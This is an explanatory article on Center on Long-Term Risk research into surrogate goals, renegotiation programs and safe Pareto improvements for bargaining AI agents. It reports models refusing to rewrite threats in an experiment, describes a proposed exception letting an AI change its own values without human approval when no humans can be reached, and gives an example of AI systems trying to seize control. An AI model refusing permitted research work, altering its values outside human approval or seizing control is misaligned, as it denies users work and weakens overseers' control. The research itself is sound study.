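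The team took 20 answers per scenario and compared how often each model gave in. With fine-tuning, the rates for burning threats and ordinary threats were closest. Three-step scaffolding came a close second, and prompting did much worse. Scaffolding with the fine-tuned translator also beat prompting. Neither fine-tuning nor scaffolding noticeably changed how the models responded to ordinary threats.

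The team also tested whether the models would start acting to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. They wrote 1,216 situations without threats in which the model could stop the burning, and measured how much its chance of doing so changed.

| Method | Match between burning and ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting, without step-by-step reasoning | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
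| Prompting, with step-by-step reasoning | Poor | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions.

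Scaffolding looks like the best of these methods, since it matched the responses almost as well as fine-tuning did and had fewer side effects. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

The paper came out in April 2026 but used models that were already old: GPT-3.5, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024. Today's models are far more capable and might need only a prompt, but that would need to be tested.

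The experiment also didn't include a threatener, so it showed how agents respond to a threat to burn money but not whether anyone would choose to make that threat. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

Scaffolding may also be easier to verify than a goal hidden in a model's weights, though the experiment didn't test this. Attested hardware could show a threatener that the checking and rewriting steps will run before the agent decides, but the threatener would still have to trust the model to carry out each step properly.

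### Will threateners switch?

A threatener who doesn't believe that Bob's agent has a surrogate goal will keep threatening what Bob cares about. Baumann argues that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, because the agent responds to ordinary threats as it did before. But once the agent has the goal, Bob has a reason to keep it secret, since announcing it could attract threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI system from the start.

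The threatener may also know better than the target which threat is easier to carry out. In the model of *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), the threatener picks the easier one. The target's average gain is the harm from the original threat, times the chance that the threatener carries out its threat, times the chance that the surrogate threat is the easier one. If that last chance is 80%, Bob gains $1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8, or $240, on average, instead of the $300 he would gain if Alice always switched.

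But making a threat easier to carry out also improves the threatener's bargaining position, which may reduce that gain for the target. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal that makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish the agent for adopting it by acting against its original goals. A goal that stays neutral is hard to find because the difficulty of carrying out threats differs between threateners and changes over time.

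### Demanding more when conflict is cheap

An agent may refuse to simulate conflicts for fear that the other agent will then demand more, a problem that Yudkowsky's procedure for settling clashes shares. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other agent takes part.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 are dividing 100 points. If agent 1 demands 60 when agent 2 agrees to simulate any conflict, but only 50 when agent 2 refuses, agent 2 is better off refusing. If agent 1 demands 60 either way, agent 1 satisfies participation independence, and agent 2 doesn't weaken its bargaining position by agreeing.

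Agent 1 may still have demanded 60 only because it expected agent 2 to join. If it had known that agent 2 would stay out, it would have demanded 50. If agent 2 stays out and demands 50, the demands are incompatible and the conflict is real, whereas two demands of 50 would have led to a deal. Agent 1 violates a stricter condition, which the agenda calls "foreknowledge independence". The agenda leaves open whether agents need to satisfy it.

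The order of decisions may matter for surrogate goals. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal first still has something to lose from later threats when it sets its demands. If it instead sets its demands first, knowing that it will later deflect any threats, it can make reckless demands.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build participation independence into what they call renegotiation programs. Each program contains an ordinary bargaining program and first computes what would happen if both sides used their ordinary programs. If that outcome is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their ordinary programs.

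The agenda gives an example in which two AI systems bargain over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both then try to seize control without the device being used.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one. The main assumption is that agents don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The agenda's argument for this is that an agent can withhold the improvement from anyone who bargains harder against it.

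This reply may not work against agents that refuse to renegotiate. Such an agent might consider only whether its opponent renegotiates, and demand more from any that does. The proof also requires agents to read each other's programs exactly and to check what those programs would have done in other circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that surrogate goals could make such checks unnecessary, because the other side might only have to verify the new goal.

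### Agreeing on an improvement

When agents have many safe Pareto improvements to choose from, they may disagree about which to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite, the meeting doesn't happen and both users get nothing. Both users would do better with the third slot than with no meeting, but each assistant might still hold out for its user's favourite.

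In their solution, each assistant lists several outcomes that it would accept. The first assistant lists the first slot and any outcome that gives the other user no more than 1. The second assistant does the same with the roles reversed. Both lists contain the third slot, so the meeting happens then. If the first assistant also listed outcomes that gave the other user more than 1, the second could remove the first slot from its own list and force a worse deal on the first user.

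DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that lists like these guarantee each agent at least what it would get from its least favourite efficient outcome, so no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. This guarantee would prevent a doomsday that both sides consider worse than surrender. But it doesn't help the two countries disputing the territory, because both expect more from war than from surrender.

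The guarantee again assumes that agents choose their programs independently and don't expect punishment for adding such outcomes to their lists. The agenda also acknowledges that the current method is flawed because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so an agent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional looks like a straightforward fix, but the researchers haven't yet confirmed that it works.

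Allowing payments gives the players more possible improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 moves. Agreements like the one over the seaway worked in many more games when the players could also pay each other. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one improvement, because the players could use them to shift gains between themselves.

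### Commitments that rule out a remedy

An agent can lose these options by committing too early. If A has bound itself to a program that buys up the part whenever B refuses, A can't switch to burning money when B adopts a surrogate goal. An agent racing to commit first is especially likely to choose a crude program like this.

Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In the agenda's example, a company forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, the AI could never get approval to adopt one. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and describes the added risk as minimal. The risk is that low only if the AI applies the exception honestly.

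The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not certain enough to do nothing. It plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to share clear failures with AI companies. It is wary of training models to put off commitments in general, because that could also delay the commitments that safe Pareto improvements need. Its researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background.
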